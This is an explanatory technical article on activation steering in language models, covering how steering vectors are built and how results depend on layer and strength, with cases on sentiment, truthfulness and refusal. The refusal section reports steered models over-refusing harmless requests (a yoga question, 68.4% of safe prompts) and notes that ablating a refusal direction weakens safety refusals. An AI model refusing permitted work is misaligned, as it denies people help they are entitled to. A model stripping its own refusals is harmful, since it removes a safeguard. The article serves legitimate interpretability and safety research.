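# Activation steering of language models during decoding: how it works, and why it depends on layer and strength

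## What is edited during decoding, and how a steering vector is built

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering numbers inside the model as it writes. The program running the model adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state at one chosen layer, usually once for each word or word fragment the model produces. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, do not change. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, while prompting changes the input text. Researchers also use the terms activation engineering and representation engineering, which cover a somewhat wider range of techniques.

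*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early demonstration. Given the prompt "I hate you because", a model continued with an insult. When the researchers added a vector computed from the words "Love" and "Hate" to the model's internal state, it continued with a declaration of love. Steering is often less successful. The same vector, added at a different layer or multiplied by a somewhat larger number, may have no visible effect or may make the text repetitive. The explanation depends on what the internal state is and what the model does with it next.

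### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers, which produce text from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model first looks up each input token in a table called the embedding matrix, which gives a vector of fixed length. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model used in much of the steering literature, this vector has 4,096 numbers (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

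The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, or activation, written h from here on.

Each layer makes two contributions. The first comes from attention, the only step at which tokens exchange information. From every hidden state the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to and including the current one, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In symbols:

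Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V

D is the length of a key, and softmax exponentiates each score in a list and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The second contribution comes from the feed-forward block, which transforms each token's state separately.

Before each block, a normalization step rescales the hidden state h to a standard size, so the block receives the direction of h but very little information about its length. This becomes important when the steering is strong. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by a final matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, and appends it to the text.

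Generation has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, since all its tokens are already available. During decoding, it generates one token at a time, using each as the next input. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens at every step, the program stores their keys and values at each layer in a key-value cache. The model computes a query for each new token and uses it to read the cache. Ordinary generation never revises old entries, so any change to a hidden state during decoding can have a lasting effect on the cache.

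### The edit and its two variants

Steering in its basic form is one line of arithmetic. At a chosen layer l, for each token that the user wants to steer, the program computes

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, with as many entries as h, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. In other papers, α appears as c, λ or "multiplier". Strengths from different papers are comparable only when the steering vectors have the same scale, because doubling v and halving α leaves the edit unchanged.

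The edit sits inside the decoding loop like this:

```
function run(tokens, steer):
    h = embed(tokens)
    for k = 1 to L:
        h = h + attention_k(normalize(h), cache_k)   # also stores new keys and values
        h = h + feedforward_k(normalize(h))
        if steer and k == l:
            h = h + alpha * v                        # the edit
    return softmax(W * normalize(h of the last token))

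p = run(prompt, steer = no)          # prefill
repeat:
    t = sample(p)
    if t ends the text: stop
    p = run(t, steer = yes)          # one decoding step
```

Adding a vector at layer l affects the generated text in three ways. The layers above l compute from the altered state, which changes the probabilities for the next token. Those layers also store altered keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. If the program samples a different token as a result, the model then continues from different text.

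Small differences in implementation matter when comparing papers. In the loop above, an unsteered prefill produces the first token of the answer. This does little harm in a long reply, but in a multiple-choice test the first token is the whole answer, so steering can't affect it. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, therefore add the vector at the opening bracket that ends the prompt, just before the answer letter.

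The same layer number can also refer to places one layer apart, because Turner and colleagues add the vector to the input of layer l and Braun adds it to the output. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes adding it to the output of the feed-forward block, just before that output joins the stream. The stated purpose is to preserve the size of the hidden states. In a Llama model this should give the same result as adding the vector to the layer's output, because the block's output enters the stream by plain addition.

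Since αv does not depend on the input, Turner and colleagues compare it to a bias term, the constant that many network components add to their output. The blog post *Implementing activation steering* mentions writing the vector into an actual bias parameter, which works only in parts of the transformer that have the right structure.

This constancy has a cost. Addition moves every hidden state by the same amount, however much of the behaviour is already there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this one of the method's major limitations, since α alone then fails to determine how the steered model behaves. Two other edits act on the component along the direction itself. Let u be v divided by its own length, so that u has length 1. The dot product h·u then measures how far h extends along u, and the two edits are:

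ablation: h ← h − (h·u)u

clamping: h ← h + (c − h·u)u

Ablation removes the component along u and leaves the rest of h unchanged. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) lists it as "projection", alongside plain addition and a conditional edit. The conditional edit adds v where h already points along it and subtracts v where h points the other way, which amplifies whatever is present. Clamping sets the component to a value c that the user picks, and ablation is the case c = 0. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) instead replaces the component with the one that another input has at the same place, which shows how much of the model's output depends on that component.

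### Building a vector from contrasting examples

The vector v is most often built from pairs of examples that differ only in the behaviour. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. Braun gives an example from a data set on short-sightedness, where a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The positive version ends with the letter for the 10 dollars, and the negative version ends with the letter for the 100.

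The recipe from there is short. Run the model on every example and record the hidden state at layer l at a fixed token position. Call the recorded states a⁺ for the examples with the behaviour and a⁻ for those without. Then average the differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the difference in means. Subtracting largely cancels what the two members of a pair share, such as topic, wording and format, and averaging over pairs reduces the effect of quirks in any single pair.

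In multiple-choice pairs, the effect of the answer letter does not cancel by itself. Panickssery and colleagues observe that the hidden states always separate by whether they come from an "A" or a "B". If "B" were the answer showing the behaviour in most questions, the result would partly be a vector for writing "B". Assigning the behaviour to each letter equally often lets the letter's effect average out.

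The choice of negative examples also shapes the vector. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) distinguishes negatives that express the opposite of the concept from negatives picked at random among texts without it. Opposites give a vector that points from the opposite towards the concept, while random negatives give one that points from ordinary text towards the concept and also includes whatever else sets the positive examples apart.

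The method needs little data. Turner and colleagues use a single pair, Braun uses 250 pairs per vector, and Hundia and colleagues use 300 multiple-choice questions or 128 pairs of free-text answers. Building a vector requires only forward passes, with no training step. Panickssery and colleagues say it takes under five minutes per vector on a single GPU.

Every token has its own hidden state, so researchers must also choose which token to read. In multiple-choice pairs, the answer letter is the natural choice because it is the only token that differs. Free text has no such token, so researchers read the last token of the prompt or response, or average over the whole response. A last token is useful because attention has by then gathered information from everything before it.

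Hundia and colleagues try all three free-text positions on five behaviours and three models. The model answers each prompt twice, once under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) that asks for the behaviour, and once under one that asks for its opposite. For the two readings from the response, they then remove the system prompt and run the model over the question and answer alone, so any difference must come from the answers. For the reading from the prompt, they keep the system prompt and stop at the last token before the answer. They interpret the state there as the model's intent, since no answer exists yet. However, that state may also encode the wording of the instruction.

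Zou and colleagues insert a text into a template that prompts the model to judge how much of a concept the text contains. They then read the activations at either the token that names the concept or the last token of the template.

Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same data sets. This fits poorly with the idea that each behaviour has one true direction, which a good method will find. Several different vectors seem to have roughly the same effect, and for some behaviours none of them works well.

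### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. Two pairs of examples give these made-up states at layer l:

- with the behaviour: (4, 7) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 6)
- without it: (3, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (2, 2)

The steering vector is v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The vector v is the average of the two pairs' differences, (1, 6) and (5, 2), neither of which points in the same direction as v.

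Projecting the four states onto u gives 8.0 and 7.6 for the examples with the behaviour, and 2.6 and 3.0 for those without. The averages are 7.8 and 2.8, a gap of 5. This gap is large compared with the scatter within each group, and the discriminability index d′ is the ratio of the gap to this scatter.

Decoding then produces two new states. The first, (4, 2), shows little of the behaviour, and the second, (5, 5), already shows much of it.

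| Edit | State (4, 2), component 4.0 | State (5, 5), component 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 1 | (7, 6), component 9.0 | (8, 9), component 12.0 |
| Ablation | (1.6, −1.2), component 0 | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 |
| Clamping, c = 7.8 | (6.28, 5.04), component 7.8 | (5.48, 5.64), component 7.8 |

Addition moves the second state to 12.0, far beyond any of the examples, where we have no evidence of how the later layers will respond. Clamping moves it by only 0.8. Ablation goes too far in the other direction, because it sets the component to zero, below every example without the behaviour. Those examples average 2.8, so clamping to 2.8 would imitate the absence of the behaviour here.

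The example also shows why strengths from different papers can't be compared directly. With v as computed, α = 1 moves a state by 5 units. Using u instead requires α = 5 for the same edit.

### Other sources of a direction

A difference in means is one of several ways to get a direction. Another is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden states whether the behaviour is present, and use its weights as v. The probe accounts for how the states scatter, so its direction can tilt away from the line between the two means when the clusters are elongated. A third method is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences between paired states and call the result a "reading vector". Principal component analysis does not need labels, but the sign of the direction it finds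 is arbitrary, so some labelled examples are needed to determine which sign corresponds to the behaviour.

Tigges and colleagues compared such directions for positive and negative sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The difference in means had a similarity of 0.991 to the probe direction, 0.946 to the direction from principal component analysis, and 0.869 to a direction they trained so that swapping the component along it would change the model's output.

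Similar directions can have quite different effects, so the choice of method matters. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, swapping components on sentences from film reviews reversed the model's classification in 53.5 per cent of cases with the trained direction, 17.4 per cent with the difference in means and 16.8 per cent with the probe.

Directions for steering can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something recognizable, and a user can add such a direction or clamp its coefficient. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which then kept mentioning the bridge. This method needs no contrasting examples, but someone has to train the autoencoder, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe as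 challenging, and then find the right feature.

### The assumption behind the method

Adding one vector to every hidden state makes sense only if the behaviour corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction that stays much the same across inputs. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are.

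The strong form is false. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they use in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak form is that only some features are linear, which is hard to refute because any nonlinear feature can be counted as an exception. It is therefore little help in predicting new behaviour, so Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity limited to one model, layer, feature and data set.

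The success of steering can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent. A steering vector for "black" would have worked poorly in that model because "black" was the wrong concept to choose.

Lee and colleagues also stress the difference between information that is present and information the model uses. A probe can detect a feature in the hidden states even if no later layer depends on it. Only an intervention, such as steering, can show that the model uses the feature. When steering works, it is evidence for a usable direction at that place in that model.

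The linear representation hypothesis has less theoretical support than papers often suggest. The proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the last layer, while experiments mostly find that steering works best in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch. The hypothesis is therefore a working assumption in most steering work.

According to Braun, smooth control would also require the behaviour to strengthen steadily as the state moves along the direction, and the directions of different features to lie at right angles, so that pushing along one leaves the others alone. Neither condition holds strictly. Braun cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. One would expect this off-target effect if the two directions overlap.

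### Where the recipe comes from, and what it leaves open

The current method developed over about two years. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used the term "steering vector" for a vector that made GPT-2 produce one exact target sentence. Their method was more laborious than the current one because it searched for each sentence's vector by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimization that also trains networks. They then found that subtracting the average vector for positive restaurant reviews from the average for negative ones gave an offset that turned a positive sentence negative.

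In 2023, Turner and colleagues dropped the optimization and subtracted the hidden states of one short prompt from those of another. They added the difference near the start of the user's prompt, not at each decoding step. Later that year, Zou and colleagues described a wider programme for reading and controlling such representations. Panickssery and colleagues then averaged the differences over hundreds of prompt pairs and added the resulting vector at every position after the prompt, which is the usual form of continuous steering. Other papers often cite their work under the first author's earlier surname, Rimsky.

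Steering strength was hard to tune from the start. In one example, Subramani and colleagues tried to change a sentence saying that the taste is excellent. Strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 had no effect. At 1.5 the model got stuck repeating "bitter taste", and at 2.0 it wrote fluently that the taste is unpleasant.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is that activation steering requires choosing a layer and a strength. In a revised version of *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) concede that this makes the method less convenient than prompting, but say good settings are stable in practice. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) call activation steering highly sensitive to both settings, because repeated edits accumulate across layers and decoding steps. They have a stake in that diagnosis because they are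 promoting a rival method that edits the key-value cache once, after the prefill. To search for good settings, Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at 5 strengths each, which took 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model.

Once the vector recipe is settled, a user still has four things to choose:

- The layer l at which to add the vector. Most recipes compute a separate vector for each layer, so changing the layer usually means changing the vector as well.
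- The strength α, including its sign.
- The tokens: the prompt, its last token only, every generated token, or just the first few.
- The inputs, that is, whether every prompt gets the same edit or whether the strength depends on the prompt, down to no steering at all for some.

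## Steering sentiment, truthfulness and refusal: three worked cases

The choice of layer, strength, tokens and inputs is easiest to follow in complete experiments. Researchers have steered sentiment, truthfulness and refusal with vectors derived from very different examples and added at different places in the model. The behaviour changed each time, but the text or the model's other abilities often got worse. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024, and later test results have been less favourable to some of it.

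### Sentiment from restaurant reviews

Subramani and colleagues steered the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. Their sentiment offset came from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews. To turn a new sentence negative, they first searched for the vector that reproduces it and then moved that vector along the offset:

z_new = z_sentence + λ (z̄_negative − z̄_positive)

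Here λ is the steering strength. The program adds z_new once, at the first token, just after the attention step of layer 7. The model's only prompt is a start marker, so the vector has to supply both the content of the sentence and its new tone.

The choice of layer was based on a different test, which measured how well the model reproduced a sentence from its vector. The test used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts the word sequences two texts share. Vectors in the middle layers scored close to 100, compared with 34 at the embedding and 7 just before the final output matrix. Vectors from layer 7 also agreed best with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. These tests show where a vector can control the text at all, but that may not be the best place to change sentiment.

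Subramani and colleagues tried ten steering strengths (λ) from 0.25 to 10. A separate classifier judged whether the sentiment had flipped, and BLEU measured how much of the original sentence remained. Steering performed about as well as an earlier system trained for the task, but much worse than methods borrowed from machine translation. With ten sentences per class, it nearly matched the trained systems.

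Their printed examples show how much the right strength varies from sentence to sentence:

- A complaint that the fries were not worth coming back for became "fries are good" at λ = 0.5.
- "The desserts were very bland" stayed as it was until 1.5, when "bland" became "tasty".
- "My goodness it was so gross" did not change until 2.0, when "gross" became "good".
- A sentence praising fresh food became "the food is bad" at 2.0. At 2.5 it became "the food was produced in the past", which is fluent but no longer a complaint.

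They also found that around each sentence's vector lies a region in which the model still writes the same sentence, which may explain these jumps. An offset has no visible effect until it leaves that region, and then the text changes abruptly.

Subramani and colleagues also tried the method on 19 other changes of style, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. It did about as well as supervised systems where the required edit was small. They used λ = 0.25 for these tests. When the right answer differs from the input by only a word or two, an output that hardly changes the input can also score well.

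Subramani (2026) writes in the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* that a single direction can flip sentiment reliably. The 2022 examples support a weaker claim, because the strength needed to flip the sentiment varies from sentence to sentence.

### Sentiment from one pair of words

Turner and colleagues replaced the 200 sentences with two words, in a method they call Activation Addition. For sentiment, they used their "Love" minus "Hate" vector in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 6 with a strength of 3. Because the edit falls near the start of the prompt, it affects later tokens only through attention to the altered positions.

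In the test, the model had to continue each of 1,000 IMDb film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and a classifier judged the results. Turner and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy), where higher values mean less natural text.

| Method | Positive to negative | Perplexity | Negative to positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.7% | 17.2 | 20.0% | 18.5 |
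| Prompting | 26.5% | 17.9 | 24.6% | 18.4 |
| Activation Addition | 39.5% | 29.2 | 34.9% | 29.3 |
| Language Model Arithmetic with a classifier | 47.1% | 17.0 | 45.9% | 17.5 |

Activation Addition shifted sentiment three times as far as prompting did, but it raised perplexity by more than half. Most of that increase seems to come from editing the activations, though an abrupt change of sentiment within a review could also contribute. Language Model Arithmetic, which combines the output probabilities of several models, flipped more reviews and left perplexity about the same (last row).

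How much steering raises perplexity also depends on the text. Turner and colleagues tried to make continuations less toxic on two data sets, using the same vector, layer and strength for both. On a standard set of prompts, the toxicity score fell from 0.127 to 0.101 and perplexity rose from 16.0 to 20.4. On text from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board, toxicity fell less, from 0.323 to 0.305, and perplexity more than doubled, from 19.3 to 48.0.

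Turner and colleagues found their settings by grid search, usually over layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20. Layer 6 and strength 3 are the lowest values in those ranges, so if the sentiment search covered the usual grid, it didn't test whether an earlier layer or a lower strength would have worked better.

Results for topics were stronger. In GPT-2 XL, a vector for weddings worked from the first layer, was most effective at layer 6 and became less effective at later layers. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the texts were about weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. In a test of factual knowledge on nearly 30,000 sentences with a missing fact, steering hardly changed the probability of the right answer. Turner and colleagues did not test reasoning.

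The paper's abstract became more cautious over time. The 2023 version claimed control "without damaging the model's performance", while the later version says that steering sometimes preserves performance on other tasks and that other methods do better.

### Truthfulness through selected attention heads

A model's activations can distinguish true answers from false ones more accurately than its written answers would suggest. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a probe on LLaMA 7B's activations was right about 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers. The comparison favours the probe, which would be right half the time by guessing. Still, the gap suggested that pushing the activations towards the "true" side during decoding might improve the answers.

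The examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you walk under a ladder, designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs.

Li and colleagues edit a smaller part of the model than the residual stream. The attention step in each layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. LLaMA 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Each head produces a short vector, which a matrix turns into a contribution to the residual stream. Li and colleagues edit the vector before the matrix acts on it.

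They built the intervention in four steps:

1. Run the model on every question followed by one of its answers, and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Train one linear probe per head to tell true answers from false ones, using four fifths of the recorded examples, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the best K. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best, in layer 14, reached 83.3 per cent.
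4. For each chosen head, take the direction θ from the average false answer to the average true one, and measure the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along it.

During decoding, the program then edits each chosen head at every new token:

x ← x + ασθ

Here x is the head's output and θ has length 1. Heads differ in how widely their outputs vary, and the factor σ adjusts for this so that a single α can be used for all of them. Suppose one head has a standard deviation of 0.1 along its direction and another has 0.4. With α = 15, the first moves by 1.5 and the second by 6. Moving both by 6 would push the first head 60 standard deviations from its usual output.

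A shift of 15 standard deviations is still far outside the data, but Li and colleagues found that it does surprisingly little damage to the model. When they shifted the heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions, the main score rose only from 30.5 to 31.2 and cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.19. They infer that changing a single head hardly affects fluency or knowledge, while a coordinated change across many heads can alter a broader tendency such as truthfulness.

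They chose the number of heads, K, and the steering strength, α, by trying combinations on 81 questions, a tenth of the total. As the strength increased, the main score rose and then fell. They settled on K = 48 and α = 15.

### What truthfulness cost

A model could get a perfect truthfulness score by answering every question with "I have no comment", which is never false. TruthfulQA therefore also measures whether each answer is informative, and the main score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. Fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers. Alpaca and Vicuna in this table are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

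| Model | Truthful (%) | Truthful × informative (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

Alpaca's main score doubled with little loss of informativeness. Vicuna lost more, with its share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the main score by the truthfulness score, falling from about 93 to 84 per cent. Its cross-entropy on ordinary web text also rose, by enough to double its perplexity. For LLaMA 7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave a main score of 49.5, better than steering alone, and combining the two methods gave 51.4.

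When asked what happens if you place a mirror by your bed, the unsteered model predicted a ghost, while the steered model replied that mirrors reflect light and don't affect sleep. Steering worked less well on the 17 weather questions, where five answers changed from false to true, one changed from true to false, and ten stayed false. When asked where it never stops raining, the model answered the rain forest without steering and the desert with it.

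The choice of heads and the strength depend on each other. Editing every head worked best at α = 5 and gave a main score of 35.4, compared with 42.3 for editing selected heads at α = 20. The direction also mattered. Using the probe's weights as the direction gave 34.8 at its best strength, α = 15, so the direction that best detects truth was not the best one for producing truthful answers.

### How the truthfulness result has held up

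The gain often disappears on newer models. In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran Inference-Time Intervention on six chat models and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The main score rose slightly in Llama 3 8B, from 48.0 to 49.3, and in Gemma 2 9B, from 58.3 to 61.5. It fell in the other four, including Llama 2 13B, where it dropped from 52.8 to 47.4.

Li and colleagues had also reported small gains on other question sets. With settings from TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, which collects real Google queries, and from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on the trivia set TriviaQA. In those tests the model only had to give a true answer a higher probability than a false one, which is weak evidence of what a steered model will write. When Wang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B write its answers freely, steering lowered the main score from 50.4 to 38.1 on Natural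 Questions, from 55.4 to 46.9 on TriviaQA, and by half on HaluEval, a test of made-up facts.

In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how narrow the useful range of steering strengths can be. They steered 48 heads in Llama 2 7B Chat and measured how often the model gave the best answer a higher probability than any false one. Without steering, it did so for 28.5 per cent of questions. Their strength values are not comparable with Li and colleagues' α.

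| Strength | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer ranked first (%) | 30.5 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 32.1 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 21.9 |

Doubling the strength from its best value made the model worse than no steering. Steering too many heads also hurt performance, with the score falling from 31.4 per cent for ten heads to 17.8 per cent for all 1,024. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the intervention cut accuracy from 40.2 to 24.5 per cent. Zhan and colleagues suspect the cause is an attention design in newer models in which several heads share keys and values.

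Both teams were promoting their own methods, so they had little reason to tune the older one carefully. In Zhan and colleagues' main comparison, Inference-Time Intervention scores 32.8 per cent on Llama 2 7B Chat, but their table of results by steering strength shows it reaching 35.2. The main comparison therefore understates what the older method can do, although Zhan and colleagues' method still scores higher, with 42.8 at its best strength.

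Scores from different papers can't be compared, as they vary even more between judges than between steering methods. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 rated 90 per cent of the unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat's answers as informative. In Zhan and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini rated 5 per cent of the same unsteered model's answers as informative. The two teams gave their judges different instructions, and their generation settings may also have differed. Steering lowered truthfulness by about one point in one test and raised it by 21 in the other.

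The trade-off is better established. *Steering When Necessary* (2025), whose method steers only some inputs, found that increasing the number of heads steered and the steering strength made Llama 2 7B Chat's answers steadily more truthful but less informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found the same problem with Activation Addition, which adds a vector to the residual stream. On Llama 3 8B, Activation Addition raised the main score by 13 per cent but made answers less informative. The paper's own method, which computes its edits from a model of how the layers respond, largely avoided this loss, raising the score by about 17 per cent while keeping more than 96 per cent of answers informative.

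Part of it comes from how the test works. Wang and colleagues quote a question about what happens if you rub an old lamp. The unsteered model answered that a genie would appear and got full marks for informativeness. Steered with their method, it answered that nothing usually happens, which the judge marked as true but uninformative.

### A direction for refusal

During training, chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction largely governs this behaviour in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

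They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. They computed it at every layer and at each token of the chat template that follows the user's instruction, because the model begins to form its response there. They tested each model's candidate vectors on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

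To induce refusal, researchers took the difference between a model's average state on harmful requests and its average state on harmless ones, then added this vector at every token in the layer it came from. They kept the vector at its original length instead of tuning its strength, so it moved the state for a harmless request by about the distance between the two averages. The models then refused harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction from a model's states weakens refusal.

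The yoga answer shows that adding the vector makes the model refuse whatever the request is, and the model then writes a reason to fit. A safer model should refuse only harmful requests, and adding the vector to every input does not achieve that.

Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, read just after it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

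*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability, and because a request is unclear. Each category has its own direction, but steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing what it should answer. The choice of direction mostly affects the style of the refusal. A single direction is therefore a fair approximation for someone who only wants more or fewer refusals, though it is a poor description of how the model represents refusal.

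### Amplifying a refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the side effects in more detail. They steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training, using a direction from a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 6. They picked that layer because the autoencoder's training loss was by far the lowest there, though training loss doesn't directly measure how well steering works.

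To find the feature, they recorded which features were active while the model refused a single request for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates to a value of 12 and counted refusals on 250 test prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect. The text usually changed only at values above 10, so they chose 10 as a compromise and 12 for maximum safety.

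The table compares both values with no steering and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. WildGuard is a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
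|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Successful attacks (Crescendo) | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Increasing the setting from 10 to 12 raised refusal of unsafe prompts by five more points. It also lowered the score on MMLU, where guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, by 23 points and halved the score on word problems. The system prompt did better than either setting against the multi-turn attack and left general ability intact, but it stopped far fewer single unsafe prompts.

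The steered model's benchmark scores fell because it got more answers wrong. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether it was refusing the questions and found no refusals. Accuracy fell in every group of MMLU subjects, including mathematics, and the model chose option C much more often than the others. Its text stayed coherent, so a quick look at a few replies would not have revealed the damage.

Refusal itself does not seem to cause the fall in benchmark scores. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy, scores could fall even further, and the model wrote that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. With a refusal feature clamped at 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B also refused more unsafe WildGuard prompts, 80 per cent instead of 60, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 68 to 59 per cent. Why one feature affects so much is still unexplained.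 O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder might offer more precise features, and that refusal could be triggered only for inputs that a separate classifier flags.

### How each team found its setting

No setting carried over from one behaviour to another, and each team had to run a search of its own:

| Case | Place | Strength | How they chose the place | How they chose the strength |
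|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | Layer 7 | λ of 0.5 to 2, depending on the sentence | Reconstruction of sentences | Ten values tried |
| Sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 6 | 3 | Grid search | Grid search |
| Truthfulness, LLaMA 7B | 48 heads | 15 standard deviations | Probe accuracy, then trials for the number of heads | Trials on 81 questions |
| Refusal, 13 chat models | One layer per model | Original length of the vector | Test of every candidate vector | No search |
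| Refusal, Phi-3 Mini | Layer 6 | Clamp at 10 or 12 | Autoencoder loss | Several values tried |

The teams measured strength in different units, but the more important difference is how they chose where to steer. Turner et al. and Arditi et al. steered at the candidate layers and looked at what the model wrote. The other three teams relied, at least in part, on a measurement that involved no steering towards the behaviour, such as the accuracy of a probe. This saves many runs, but it helps only if the places where a behaviour is easy to detect are also the places where it is easy to change.

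## Measuring the effect wanted and the damage done

A search over layers and strengths keeps whichever setting scores best, so it needs one score for the target behaviour and another for text quality. If it scores only the behaviour, it tends to choose too strong an edit, because broken text can score well. When quality is the only score, the search usually chooses no steering.

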